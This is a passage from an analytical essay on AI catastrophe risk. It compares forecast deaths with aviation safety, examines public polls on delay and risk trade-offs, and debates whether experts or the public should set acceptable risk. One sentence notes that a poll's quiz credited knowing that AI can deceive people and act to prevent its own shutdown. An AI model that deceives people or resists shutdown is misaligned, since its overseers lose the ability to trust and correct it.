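| Deaths in the catastrophe | Expected deaths per year | Compared with aviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | about 270 | 1.8 times |
| 800 million | about 213,000 | 1,400 times |
| 2.25 billion | 600,000 | 4,000 times |
| 8 billion | about 2.1 million | 14,000 times |

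The Delphi study defined a catastrophe as at least a million deaths, while some forecasting tournaments required 800 million. The average would be about 2.25 billion deaths per catastrophe if a fifth of catastrophes killed everyone and the rest killed a tenth of humanity. This is a guess at Noetel's method, but it shows that "4,000 times" can't follow from the 2% forecast alone.

The comparison also sets a count of past deaths beside a judgement about events that may never happen. Everyone would notice five crashes a day within a week. If the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 is 2%, the most likely death toll from one is zero in every year of the century. Expected deaths are a legitimate way to compare a steady toll with a rare disaster, but describing the risk as daily crashes obscures the difference between the two.

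Noetel's argument doesn't depend on the exact multiple, though. If a catastrophe would kill 2.25 billion people, AI would match aviation only if the chance of one by 2100 were below 1 in 200,000. Even if the forecasters overestimated the risk a hundredfold, AI would still exceed the aviation standard by a factor of 40. But a standard this strict is hard to apply. Nobody knows how to show that the chance of an unprecedented disaster is 1 in 200,000 rather than 1 in 20,000, so a regulator who took the 94% literally could never approve an advanced system.

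The British nuclear industry's standard leads to a different conclusion. Spread over 8 billion people, 600,000 deaths a year is a risk of about 1 in 13,000 per person. That is just below the industry's limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, so an operator could continue while reducing the risk. At 4.5 million deaths a year, the risk would be about 1 in 1,800, which is over the limit. However, a limit on each person's risk was never meant to cover the possibility of everyone dying at once.

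It is also unclear which AI systems the Australians had in mind. Someone who pictures a medical chatbot or a self-driving car can reasonably expect it to be as safe as air travel, since those systems can build up a safety record of their own. Noetel applies their answers to catastrophes from far more advanced AI. People might well demand even more safety from such systems, but the aviation question doesn't show that they would.

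For smaller disasters, the public may expect less harm than specialists do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does 100 billion dollars in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70%, and the general public at 35%, which reverses the usual gap between experts and the public. People may therefore demand that AI be as safe as air travel partly because they think it is already closer to that standard than the forecasters do.

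### What people would give up for safety

SARA's trade-off questions reveal more about acceptable risk than the aviation comparison does. Noetel reports that 80% of respondents would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and that a majority supported even a 50-year delay. About half would not accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

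The last result implies that up to half of Australians would accept a 1% risk for a large enough reward. If all of them would, at least 44% of respondents both accepted that risk and expected AI to be as safe as flying. For a catastrophe that killed billions, 1% is about 2,000 times the risk that the aviation standard would allow. The two answers can be consistent, because the aviation question mentioned no particular benefit, and people have long accepted more risk from activities they consider more beneficial, as the League of Women Voters did in 1978. So the level of risk the public accepts may depend on the benefit.

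The delay question has a different weakness. Its premise was that waiting ten years would cut the risk by nine-tenths, but nobody knows whether that is true, so a real government couldn't promise it. Safety research might cut the risk by more in that time, or a less careful developer might take the lead. Respondents also gave up nothing by choosing delay, whereas a patient hoping for a new treatment might see a ten-year wait differently.

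People don't always choose the option with the lowest measured risk. In March, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that most Americans would want a human involved in reading their medical scans even if the AI had proved more accurate. This can be reasonable if the human catches mistakes the AI misses or if the patient wants somebody to answer for an error, and a regulator who looked only at accuracy would miss both reasons.

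### Who should decide how much risk is acceptable

A common answer is that specialists should estimate the risk and the public or its representatives should decide whether to accept it. An engineer may know better than anyone how likely a reactor is to fail, but that doesn't entitle the engineer to decide how much danger people nearby should live with. The experts in the study by Saeri and colleagues judged AI users and the general public to be the most vulnerable to AI's risks, but held others mainly responsible for addressing them. That is a good reason to give the public a say in how much risk is allowed.

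In practice, estimating a risk is hard to separate from deciding whether to accept it, because the estimate already involves choices about what matters. When Saeri and colleagues set the financial threshold for a catastrophe at 100 billion dollars, they were deciding how much loss counts as catastrophic. Deciding whether to accept a risk also requires facts, since a citizen can't sensibly accept or reject a 1% risk without knowing what it would take to reduce it.

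Critics of letting the public decide argue that people can't choose well among technical options that nobody has explained to them. Awareness is low. Melbourne Business School found that 77% of Australians considered AI regulation necessary but 90% were unaware of any AI laws or policies. In the Safe AI Campaign's poll, only 9% had heard of the country's AI Safety Institute or its National AI Plan. People who don't know which rules exist may ask for one already in force, or be satisfied by a new one that changes nothing.

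Voters can reasonably say which outcomes they won't tolerate from AI and leave the engineering to specialists, just as they demand safe planes without knowing much about how regulators certify them. Better-informed people might not be more permissive. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 79% of people who scored well on a quiz about current AI considered possible extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. The quiz's content partly explains this gap, because respondents earned points for knowing that AI can deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown. But people who described their own knowledge as advanced were unusually open to unrestricted development.

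The Program for Public Consultation came closest to testing whether explaining a proposal changes people's opinion of it. Its respondents read a briefing on each proposal, then arguments for and against it, which experts from both sides had reviewed. Between 59% and 69% found the arguments against regulating decision-making AI convincing, including the warning that caution would hurt innovation, while 77% to 84% found the arguments in favour convincing. Large majorities still supported the test and government audits. Support for the test had barely changed in more than a year, from 81% in 2024.

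These people had clearly considered an objection and recognized its strength, which most polls can't show. However, the published results include only the final answers, so we don't know how many people the briefing persuaded. Respondents also read it alone and couldn't question a specialist or argue with one another, as members of a citizens' assembly do. The proposals covered biased decisions, deepfakes and autonomous weapons. The survey is good evidence that ordinary people can weigh rules about familiar uses of AI, but it didn't test whether they can make the harder choice of a compute threshold or an acceptable chance of catastrophe.

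Americans polled by the Future of Life Institute ranked international scientific organisations first, national regulators a close second and AI companies fourth when asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI. The public would therefore leave much of the decision to experts, whose estimates of the risk of catastrophe differ by a factor of about a hundred.

The open letter that accompanied the poll calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in", according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. Neither condition comes with a way to tell when it has been met. If LeCun and Yampolskiy both had to agree, the prohibition might never end, but a looser test would require somebody to choose which scientists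 count. Public buy-in is no easier to measure, and a government that relied on polls would have to settle the wording in advance, because the same Australians gave strict rules either 36% or 69% support depending on whether they could choose a middle option.
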